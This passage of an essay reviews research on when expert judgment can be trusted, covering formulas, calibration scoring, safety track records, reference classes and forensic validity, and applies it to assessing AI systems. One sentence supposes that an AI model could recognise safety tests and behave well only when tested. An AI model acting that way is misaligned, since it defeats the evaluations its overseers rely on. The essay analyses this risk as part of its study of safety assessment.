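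Suppose *E* is 0.6, *G* and *S* are both 0.8, and *C* is zero. The expert's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.38. A formula that copies the expert's weights is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The expert would need a *C* of 0.2 to match the formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small.

Kaufmann and Wittmann examined 35 studies of formulas that copy a judge. Overall, the formulas were more accurate than the judges, with no clear sign that this depended on the field or the judges' expertise. There are exceptions, such as a 1976 study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and the formulas that copied them 72 percent. But when Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 percent of the formulas were more accurate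 than the officer they copied.

Dawes showed that even much cruder formulas can work. In one study, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students some time after admission. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the student's college correlated 0.48 with those ratings. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19, but Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students. All the students had been admitted, so the 0.19 doesn't reflect any success the committee had in rejecting weak applicants.

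Equal weights even did better than weights that Dawes fitted to half of the students, which reached 0.38 when he tested them on the other half. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per fact before they beat equal weights. Another crude formula predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love.

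Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which facts to look at but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. But the doctors had also recorded particular features of each biopsy, and a formula that combined those features did predict survival.

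### Being sure and being right

These findings would matter less if experts felt unsure when they were wrong. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether they do, in an experiment that the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes. Psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates read a case study of a man in four parts. After each part they answered questions about his personality and behaviour and said how likely each answer was to be correct. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get 20 percent right.

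After reading the first part, people got 26 percent right and were 33 percent confident on average. Reading the rest raised their confidence to 53 percent but their accuracy to only 28 percent. The psychologists did not differ significantly from the students. This was one small experiment about one patient, so the exact figures may not carry over to other cases.

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians judged matters such as diagnoses and the risk of violence. *EBDM session2*, a set of lecture slides that quotes the paper, puts the correlation between confidence and accuracy at about 0.15. If clinicians were right half the time and felt confident half the time, that correlation would make them right in 57.5 percent of the cases where they felt confident and 42.5 percent of the others. Learning that a clinician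 felt confident would therefore raise the probability that the judgment was right only from 50 to 57.5 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35.

Political experts have a poor record too. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published the results of many years spent collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task rather than the experts, pointing out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could have been female, and that nobody could have forecast how the twentieth century would have gone in that case.

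Kahneman and Klein go too far in calling the task "simply impossible". Kaufmann and Wittmann list Tetlock among the reviewers who found that statistical models predicted better than people, so there must have been some pattern to find. Kahneman and Klein themselves say that formulas can exploit patterns too weak for people to use reliably.

### Where experts do well

Weather forecasters give useful probabilities for rain. Chess masters are an even clearer case of sound expert judgment, because they earn their ratings by winning games. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. Larrick and Feiler (2015) explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less direction.

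Later research suggested that chess masters recognise positions. After a brief look at a board, they recalled it better than novices did if the position came from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. By one estimate, a master knows between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

Kahneman and Klein wanted to know what separates chess masters from political forecasters. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent a career studying mistaken intuitions and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within moments. They ended up agreeing that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

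- The environment provides valid cues, meaning that things the expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next.
- The expert has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

An experienced fire commander usually meets both conditions. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and the commander has seen many fires. Someone who picks shares gets plenty of feedback but has no valid cues, because share prices already reflect any useful public information. A fire commander at a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may have valid cues but has had no chance to learn them.

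Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, which gave them the disease and would have given the doctor an impressive track record.

The lens model explains the environment's importance in a similar way. If an expert has no special insight, so that *C* is zero, their accuracy can't exceed *E*, however talented or experienced they are. This is also why Kahneman and Klein don't think experts must be incompetent if formulas outperform them. Most of the studies comparing the two involved outcomes that were hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too.

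The conditions are useful to a listener because they don't include how sure the expert feels, and a listener may be able to find out whether an expert gets feedback without understanding the subject. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn how to judge players but paid too much attention to their looks. It can also be hard to tell whether an environment has valid cues, and Kahneman and Klein admit that Tetlock's result was not obvious in advance. The conditions therefore help a listener decide which experts might be reliable, but someone still has to check those experts' accuracy.

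### Skill that stops at the next task

Professionals usually meet the conditions in some parts of their job but not others, which may be why weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise". They draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which researchers had found real expertise, such as livestock judges and test pilots, and others in which experienced people performed poorly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

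Experts may not notice when they move from a task they are skilled at to one they are not. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, and may have had years of feedback on such judgments. The similar-sounding question of whether the company's shares are too cheap also depends on what everyone else already expects, and the analyst may have no skill at judging that. The analyst may still feel just as sure, and Kahneman and Klein say that observers also find it hard to see where an expert's skill ends.

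Some professions are better at recognising the limits of their expertise. According to Klein, weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their area. Klein thinks clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes teach people where their competence ends. Good doctors sometimes realise that a case fits no pattern they know and start looking for the diagnosis more deliberately, so an expert who admits that a case is unfamiliar may be showing skill.

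### In defence of the experts

Defenders of clinical judgment argue that an expert can notice a rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out. In the best-known example, from Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because the professor goes most weeks. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

But experts also see broken legs that aren't there. Suppose a formula is right in 70 percent of ordinary cases. An expert overrules it in 10 cases with a real broken leg, where it would have been wrong, and in 30 ordinary cases on a mistaken hunch. The expert gains 10 correct answers in the first group. In the second, the expert spoils 21 correct answers and happens to fix 9 wrong ones, so the overrides leave two fewer correct answers overall. The very low values of *C* in studies suggest that mistaken overrides often offset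 the justified ones.

However, such totals count all mistakes as equally bad. If the 10 real cases were dangerous systems that the formula had passed, and the 21 spoiled answers were safe systems that now needed another inspection, most people would be glad to have the expert. The argument from broken legs is therefore a good reason to listen when an expert raises an alarm, especially about a specific fact that others can check. It is a weaker reason to trust an expert who offers only a confident feeling that all is well.

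Defenders also object that the studies are unfair to experts, because many gave clinicians a page of scores instead of a patient. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterwards. A study that turns every case into a list of facts may therefore hide some of what experts can do.

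The older evidence about predicting crime has other weaknesses. According to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, two thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many used legal decisions as a stand-in for expert judgment. These weaknesses matter less now that Viljoen and colleagues have looked only at direct comparisons. The risk tools still predicted offending better than experts did, even after the analysis allowed for the risk of bias. The fairness objection may explain some of the gap between experts and formulas, but it doesn't show that a particular expert is accurate.

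### When there is no formula either

For new technology, the most important objection to using a formula is that it requires data. Kahneman and Klein say that building one takes a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar cases, and some assurance that conditions won't change and make the formula obsolete. Bankers have records of many thousands of loans, including which borrowers defaulted. Nobody has comparable records showing which AI systems similar to the newest one caused serious harm.

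Dawes proposed ways to manage without outcome data, such as choosing the facts that seem important and adding them up with equal weights. This works if people know which facts matter and whether each one counts for or against. University staff have good reason to think that higher grades count in an applicant's favour, but people assessing a new AI model may not know which way a fact counts. Good behaviour in safety tests would normally count in the model's favour, but it might mean very little if the model can recognise a test. Kuncel and colleagues answer the charge that formulas go out of date by saying that they cope well with change unless a fact that used to count in favour begins to count against. They add that nobody has ever observed such a reversal in hiring, but hiring has decades of studies behind it.

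The other way is to copy the expert, as Goldberg did. A copy would make an AI assessor's verdicts more consistent, but its accuracy would be *G* × *E*. If the assessor's usual way of weighing test results is unrelated to danger, *G* is zero, and so is the copy's accuracy.

The research is therefore a reason to trust an AI assessor's unaided judgment less, but it doesn't provide a proven formula to use instead. When data are scarce, Kuncel and colleagues suggest asking experts, preferably several, to set the weights and then applying them by rule. AI assessors could do this by agreeing before the tests how much each result should count, and using the same weights for every model. This would make their verdicts more consistent across models, but nobody could tell whether the weights were good until some outcomes were known.

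## What must a track record contain to support a new judgment?

Long experience is not a track record unless somebody can work out from it how often the expert was right. That takes five things:

1. The expert wrote down each prediction before anyone knew the outcome, in terms definite enough to be wrong.
2. Somebody found out what happened. Forensic examiners, for example, can compare fingerprints for decades without learning which of their matches were mistaken.
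3. Somebody scored the predictions by a rule chosen in advance.
4. There were enough cases to tell skill from luck.
5. The cases resembled the one the expert is judging now.

The scoring rule matters because two rules can rank the same experts differently, as Cooke showed in *Response to discussants* (2008). Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is timid, so that it never rains when this forecaster gives a chance below 50 percent and always rains when the chance is above 50. The timid forecaster gets a much better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, despite being badly calibrated. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the timid forecaster, but someone who needs to take a figure like 5 percent at face value should prefer the calibrated one. Whoever sets up a track record therefore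 has to decide what the predictions will be used for.

### Cooke's classical model

Analysts often consult experts about things that nobody will observe for decades, if ever, so they can't wait for a record to build up. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way round this in 1988, now known as the classical model. It gives each expert a short test in their own field and uses the results to decide how much their other answers count. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that analysts have used it with more than a hundred panels, on subjects including volcanoes, public health and aeronautics. It works as follows:

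1. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. The answers might come from unpublished data or a report that is about to appear. General knowledge won't do, since experts are no better at it than other people.
2. For every seed question and every real question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. They should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. The range between them should therefore contain the truth nine times in ten.
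3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten seed questions, such an expert would miss three or more times in 7 percent of cases, so three misses score about 0.07. Four misses score 0.01 and five score 0.002. (This is slightly simplified, because the full score also checks how many answers fall on each side of the middle figures.)
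4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who says that between 3 and 90 percent of a population has met some hazard has said very little.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and weights the rest in proportion to their products. The cutoff is the one that gives the combined experts the best score.
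6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities for the real questions.

In one study that Colson and Cooke describe, nine experts estimated the damage done by foreign species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions asked about matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. Here are the results for four of the experts and for two ways of combining the panel:

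| Source | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.27 | 0.124 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 0.70 | 0.068 | 35% |
| Expert 5 | 0.0007 | 1.13 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.86 | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| All nine, weighted equally | 0.044 | 0.31 | 0.014 | |
| Experts 6 and 2, weighted as above | 0.928 | 0.26 | 0.240 | |

Expert 6's weight is 0.124 divided by the sum of 0.124 and 0.068, or about 0.65. The other seven experts got no weight. Expert 9 gave the narrowest ranges on the seed questions and had the worst calibration, while Expert 6 gave the widest and had the best. Expert 9's narrow ranges couldn't make up for poor calibration, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by factors of thousands or more.

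Using the two remaining experts' estimates, the study put the yearly loss to sport fishing at $106 million, with a 5 percent chance that it exceeded $800 million.

Experts often score poorly on calibration. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 established specialists had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Asking colleagues who is best doesn't seem to identify the experts who perform well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance.

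### Testing the weights on other questions

The weighted pair's score of 0.240 overstates how well the method works, because the weights were tested on the same 13 questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested them on the missing one. The weighted experts beat an equally weighted panel in 9 of 14 studies. If weighting made no difference, they would win at least that many about 21 percent of the time.

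Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against the method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads appears to deserve four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. The same happens to any head the analyst leaves out.

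Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues (2014) later tested every possible division of the seed questions, which is 1,022 divisions for a study with ten questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, fixed some errors in Eggstaff's code and applied the corrected code to the 33 newer studies.

| Test | How it divided the seed questions | Weighted experts did better in |
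|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Left out one at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Used each half to predict the other | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Tried every division | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | Set weights on 80 percent, tested on the rest | 26 of 33 studies |

A result as good as 26 out of 33 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the weights do carry over to some extent. But the benefit comes from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted experts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panel, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. That may be worse for a safety regulator, who cares most about the rare outcomes that narrow ranges leave out. The benefit also varies a lot between studies. In the Great Lakes study, the weighted experts' combined score was more than ten times the equally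 weighted panel's on the questions that set the weights, but only 2 percent higher in the 80 percent test.

A more basic objection is that these tests only show that performance on seed questions predicts performance on other seed questions, not on the real questions, whose answers hardly ever become known. According to Colson and Cooke, analysts later observed those answers in 2 of the 45 studies up to 2006 and in none of the 33 newer ones. In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions were about actual fishing and tourism in 2006, while some of the real questions were about what the 2006 figures would have been if the seaway had never opened. Nobody can check the answers to those questions, and an expert who is good at estimating official statistics may not be good at estimating what they would have been without the foreign species that arrived by ship.

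The objection applies more to good scores than to bad ones. If an expert's ranges keep missing the truth on ordinary questions in their own field, it would be odd to expect better on harder and less familiar ones. A good score shows only that the expert can judge uncertainty on questions like the seeds. Colson and Cooke recommend choosing seed questions that resemble the questions under study, and accept that reviewers will reject the weights if they don't find the resemblance convincing.

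### How little a short record proves

Most of these panels answered only about ten seed questions. An overconfident expert's 90 percent ranges might contain the truth only 70 percent of the time. On ten questions, that expert has a 65 percent chance of missing three or fewer, and would then score 0.07 or better.

Safety records are often simpler than this. Someone has observed a number of similar cases, *n*, and nothing has gone wrong. If each case independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, and usually draw the line where its chance falls to 5 percent. This gives the 95 percent upper limit:

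*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A proofreader who has found no typos in 20 pages can conclude only that fewer than about 15 percent of pages have one (Cook, 2010, *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*). This limit comes from a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean cases, which approximates the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The exact limit for 20 cases is 13.9 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. It recommended the shortcut for series of more than 30 patients, where it is more accurate. Getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 clean cases.

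An assessor who has cleared 20 AI systems, none of which caused harm, is in the same position as the proofreader. Even if as many as 14 percent of the systems this assessor clears were dangerous, the clean record wouldn't be very surprising. The record doesn't show much skill either, because an assessor who calls every system safe could well have the same record. A record needs to include some dangerous systems to show that an assessor can recognise danger.

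Some statisticians object to treating the upper limit as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use everything they know about a risk, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the caution compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose each of a machine's ten parts has passed 300 trials. The ten limits of 1 percent add up to 10 percent, but the machine's risk would be that high only if every part's risk were at its limit. These are good reasons to use other information where it exists, but they don't make 20 clean cases any stronger as evidence.

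### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of civil aircraft, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

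Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some number of hours, *t*₀, without failing. Using Bayes' rule, they found that the observer should give it this chance of running for another *t* hours:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. It has about a one in a million chance of running another billion. For even odds of a billion more hours, the observer must see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

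An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini found that anyone who wants even odds of a million clean hours, and will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million before starting. They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief:

- The developer's earlier products may all have succeeded. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the chance that the next one succeeds after *n* successes in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5 percent chance of failure. (This is lower than the 14 percent above because it is an average over the possible failure rates, not an upper limit.)
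- Programmers can fix faults as they appear, but the commonest faults appear first, so each further improvement takes longer. In data from one control system, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing.
- Separate teams can write backup versions of the program. This helps less than one might hope, because different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

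Each kind of evidence adds something, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even together they fall far short of what these requirements demand.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the evidence for such products comes from using very many copies, and they claim that nobody can establish this kind of reliability before a product goes into use. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance, for example, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

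Buhl and colleagues illustrate an AI safety case with a target of less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The same limit applies here, because by the 3/*n* rule a clean record would have to cover 30 million years to support that target.

### Which record applies?

All these calculations assume that someone has already decided which past cases count as similar. Suppose a company has written a new program for landing aircraft, and a buyer wants to know how likely it is to work. The figures in this example are invented.

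| Reference class | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company's earlier products | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Other companies' landing programs | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Programs written with the same new tools | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The new program is the first to belong to all three classes, so the buyer can't tell from the data which success rate to use. Littlewood and Strigini say that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity for settling such questions, and ask whether a program that lands an aircraft is even similar to one that controls it in flight.

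Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define probability as the frequency of an event in some class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that a buyer who calls 97.5 percent simply their degree of belief still faces the real difficulty of working out what objective considerations should constrain that belief.

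The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible when one class is part of another, such as young drivers among all drivers. But a narrower class has fewer cases, so its failure rate is less certain. If only 20 of 300 failure-free cases closely resemble the new one, using just those 20 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to 14 percent. The advice also doesn't help the aircraft buyer, because none of the three classes contains another.

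Statistical methods can make the choice of reference class more consistent. The legal scholar Edward Cheng, whose proposal is discussed in a University of Kent blog post, suggests comparing classes using Akaike's information criterion, a formula that scores a model on how well it fits past data and penalises complexity. This needs plenty of data on the features that might matter. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. They therefore help an insurer with a million drivers much more than a buyer with one landing program.

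Knowing why past cases failed can also justify a choice. If the three unsuccessful landing programs all failed because of a sensor that the new one doesn't use, the buyer has a good reason to give their failures less weight. But this reason comes from understanding how the programs work, so the track record no longer supports the judgment by itself.

Without such knowledge, the buyer can at least choose the class before seeing its success rate, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one. It also helps to check whether the choice affects the decision. A buyer who requires a 99 percent chance of success can turn the program down without choosing a class, since none of the three rates is that high. A buyer who would accept 90 percent has to decide whether the company's own products are the right comparison. Similarly, anyone who relies on an assessor's record with earlier AI models has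 to decide whether those models are comparable to the new one. That decision is also an expert judgment, probably one without a track record.

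## How do courts and forensic scientists treat experience without measured accuracy?

Courts regularly hear from confident experts who have decades of experience but whose accuracy nobody has measured. In the United States, a judge decides whether such an expert may give the jury an opinion. Over the past thirty years, federal judges have moved from asking whether an expert's field accepts a method towards asking whether the method works.

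### What judges ask of an expert

Before 1993, some federal courts used what lawyers call the Frye test, which asked only whether a method had won general acceptance (Margaret Berger describes it in the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*). In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a drug for morning sickness, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to examine the expert's reasoning themselves. It suggested several things to consider:

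- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

Testing and error rates are direct evidence of how often the method gives the right answer, while peer review and acceptance are more like the credentials and agreement on Goldman's list.

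In *GE v Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts agreed, relying partly on four studies of workers. Two of the studies stopped short of suggesting a link between PCBs and lung cancer, the third was about a mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible causes of cancer. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the experts' testimony, because judges need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert" (Latin for "he himself said it"). The Court accepted that the experts had data, but said a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

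*Kumho Tire* (1999) extended this to experts who rely on experience rather than science. After a tyre blew out and a passenger died, a tyre analyst looked at the tyre, felt it and blamed a defect, on the theory that a misused tyre would show at least two of four physical signs (*Kumho Tire Co. Ltd. v. Carmichael*). The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this opinion. It said judges must also check technical and other specialised experts, but the Daubert list is flexible and need not apply in every case. In court, an expert must always show "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field show at work.

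That standard works well for engineers, whose field tests its methods. It is much less useful when a field has never measured its accuracy, because an expert can be as rigorous as any colleague and still be wrong most of the time.

### Why casework teaches so little

Several forensic fields relied on experience without measured accuracy. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, reviewed methods that compare marks from a crime scene with a suspect's fingerprints, teeth, gun or shoes. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) says that a method needs "foundational validity" before anyone can rely on it. Studies must have shown that the method is repeatable (an examiner gives the same answer twice), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, with measured error rates that suit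 the intended use.

For DNA from a single person, scientists can check each step of the laboratory procedure and calculate how often two people would match by chance. This is close to understanding the mechanism. Fingerprint examiners judge for themselves whether two prints are similar enough, so nobody can check the steps. PCAST therefore asks for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples and researchers who know the right answers count the mistakes. These studies produce a track record without explaining how examiners reach their verdicts.

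The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) says that neither experience nor confidence can replace measured error rates. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the unit made one error in every 11 million cases, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. But that rate is correct only if the unit knew of every mistake, and examiners rarely learn from casework whether their identifications were right.

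Sometimes a better method makes it possible to check many of the experts' past judgments at once. When FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that the bureau's examiners had judged indistinguishable under a microscope, they found that 9 pairs came from different people. A later review found scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95 percent of the cases in which FBI hair examiners had testified against a defendant at trial.

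Some fields had built the examiner's confidence into the definition of a match. An association of firearms examiners says that two marks share an origin if they are in "sufficient agreement", meaning it is a "practical impossibility" that another tool made the mark. PCAST called this definition circular. The FBI Laboratory replied that practical impossibility is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

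PCAST accepts experience in some settings. A surgeon, for example, may be able to judge from experience whether another surgeon acted properly. But only measurement can establish how often two people's fingerprints look alike.

### Fingerprints and bite marks

After critics pointed out in 2009 that fingerprint examiners had no measured error rate, the FBI Laboratory helped produce one. The study, which Ulery and three colleagues published in 2011, had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave by accident, and a clear print taken from a known finger. Examiners could say that the prints came from the same source or from different sources, or that they couldn't tell.

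A false positive is a match declared between prints from different people, and it can send an innocent person to prison. PCAST calculates the false positive rate from conclusive results only, because an inconclusive result is seldom evidence against anyone. It also reports the 95 percent upper confidence limit, which is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results.

| Method and study | False positives | Upper limit | PCAST's view of the method |
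|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI study | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 | Valid, if experts report the error rates |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 | As above |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 | Not yet valid, with only one suitable study |
| Bite marks, several weak studies | Typically over 1 in 10 | – | Far from valid |

The examiners in the FBI study made false negatives much more often than false positives, wrongly excluding 7.5 percent of the pairs from the same finger. An exclusion is therefore much weaker evidence than a match. Examiners are several hundred times as likely to report a match when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't, but at most about 13 times (100/7.5) as likely to report an exclusion when the prints come from different fingers as when they come from the same one.

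Fingerprint examiners are skilled at rejecting prints that look alike but come from different fingers. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* reports an experiment in which 36 experts and 36 novices had 20 seconds to judge each pair of prints. Both groups recognised 71 percent of the true matches, but novices also declared a match for 50 percent of the pairs from different fingers, compared with 8.5 percent for experts. The likelihood ratio of a declared match was therefore 1.4 for novices and 8.4 for experts.

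PCAST found no properly designed black-box study of whether bite-mark examiners can match a suspect's teeth to marks on a victim's skin. In the existing studies, false-positive rates were typically above 10 percent and sometimes far above. Even at 10 percent, the likelihood ratio of a declared match can't exceed 10. Some of the studies probably overstated examiners' accuracy. Examiners also couldn't agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

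Both kinds of examiner had long experience and professional bodies, and both had testified in criminal trials. No one could have told from their confidence which kind was worth listening to.

### Objections from both sides

Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objected that PCAST had invented the concept of foundational validity and was trying to set its own thresholds for admitting evidence while claiming to leave admissibility to the courts. He has a point about the law, since *Kumho Tire* doesn't require an error rate in every case. But admitting a method doesn't make it more accurate, and jurors still need to know how often it fails.

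Some bite-mark practitioners warned that excluding their evidence would let guilty people go free. PCAST answered that the remedy would be a method that works, but advised against spending much money looking for one. Some forensic scientists feared that studying examiners' mistakes would distract from developing objective methods, though others replied that such studies received too little money to do so. In a later addendum, PCAST repeated that only empirical testing can show a subjective method is valid.

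PCAST did influence the federal rules of evidence. Its co-chair, Eric Lander, telephoned the official who drafts changes to the rules and asked whether the rules committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702, which governs experts, as an excuse to attach a long note on forensic reliability. The official recounts the call in Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. The amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 went further. The side calling an expert must now show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets the rule's requirements (Carlton Fields, *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*). The committee also stressed that an opinion must stay within what the method can support (Federalist Society, *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*). In its note, the committee tells forensic experts to avoid claiming 100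 percent certainty if their method is subjective (JD Supra, *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*).

More recent critics think PCAST was too lenient about fingerprints. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, point out that PCAST approved the method on the basis of two studies, and that only one similar study of fingerprints has appeared since. (*Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes comparable research on palm prints, with 0.7 percent false positives and 9.5 percent false negatives.) They also argue that there is no single method to approve, because examiners follow the same sequence of steps but have no common standard for how many features must agree before they declare a match. Measured false-positive rates range from under 1 percent to over 18 percent, and nobody knows how much of that variation comes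 from differences in how examiners work.

This objection is serious because computer searches of large databases increasingly turn up prints that are very similar but belong to someone else, and examiners make more mistakes on those. The examiners in the studies also knew researchers were testing them, and usually had better prints than they would get from a crime scene. A match from a fingerprint examiner is still strong evidence in the conditions researchers have tested, but its strength is much harder to judge in an unusual case.

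### Witnesses with no record at all

Someone who sees a robbery has probably never had to identify a robber before. They have no track record and can't explain how their memory produced its answer, so it might seem that their confidence should count for little. But Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, found that it can count for a lot if the police follow five rules when they show the witness a lineup:

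1. The lineup contains one suspect, and the others (usually five or more) are "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out.
3. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
4. The officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect.
5. The officer records how confident the witness is as soon as they choose.

Wixted and Wells combined 15 studies that broadly met these conditions. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 90 to 100 percent confidence were right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for those with 0 to 20 percent confidence. The culprit was typically in half of the lineups, so random picking would have made 50 percent of suspect identifications correct. High confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 33, and low confidence a ratio of about 1.8.

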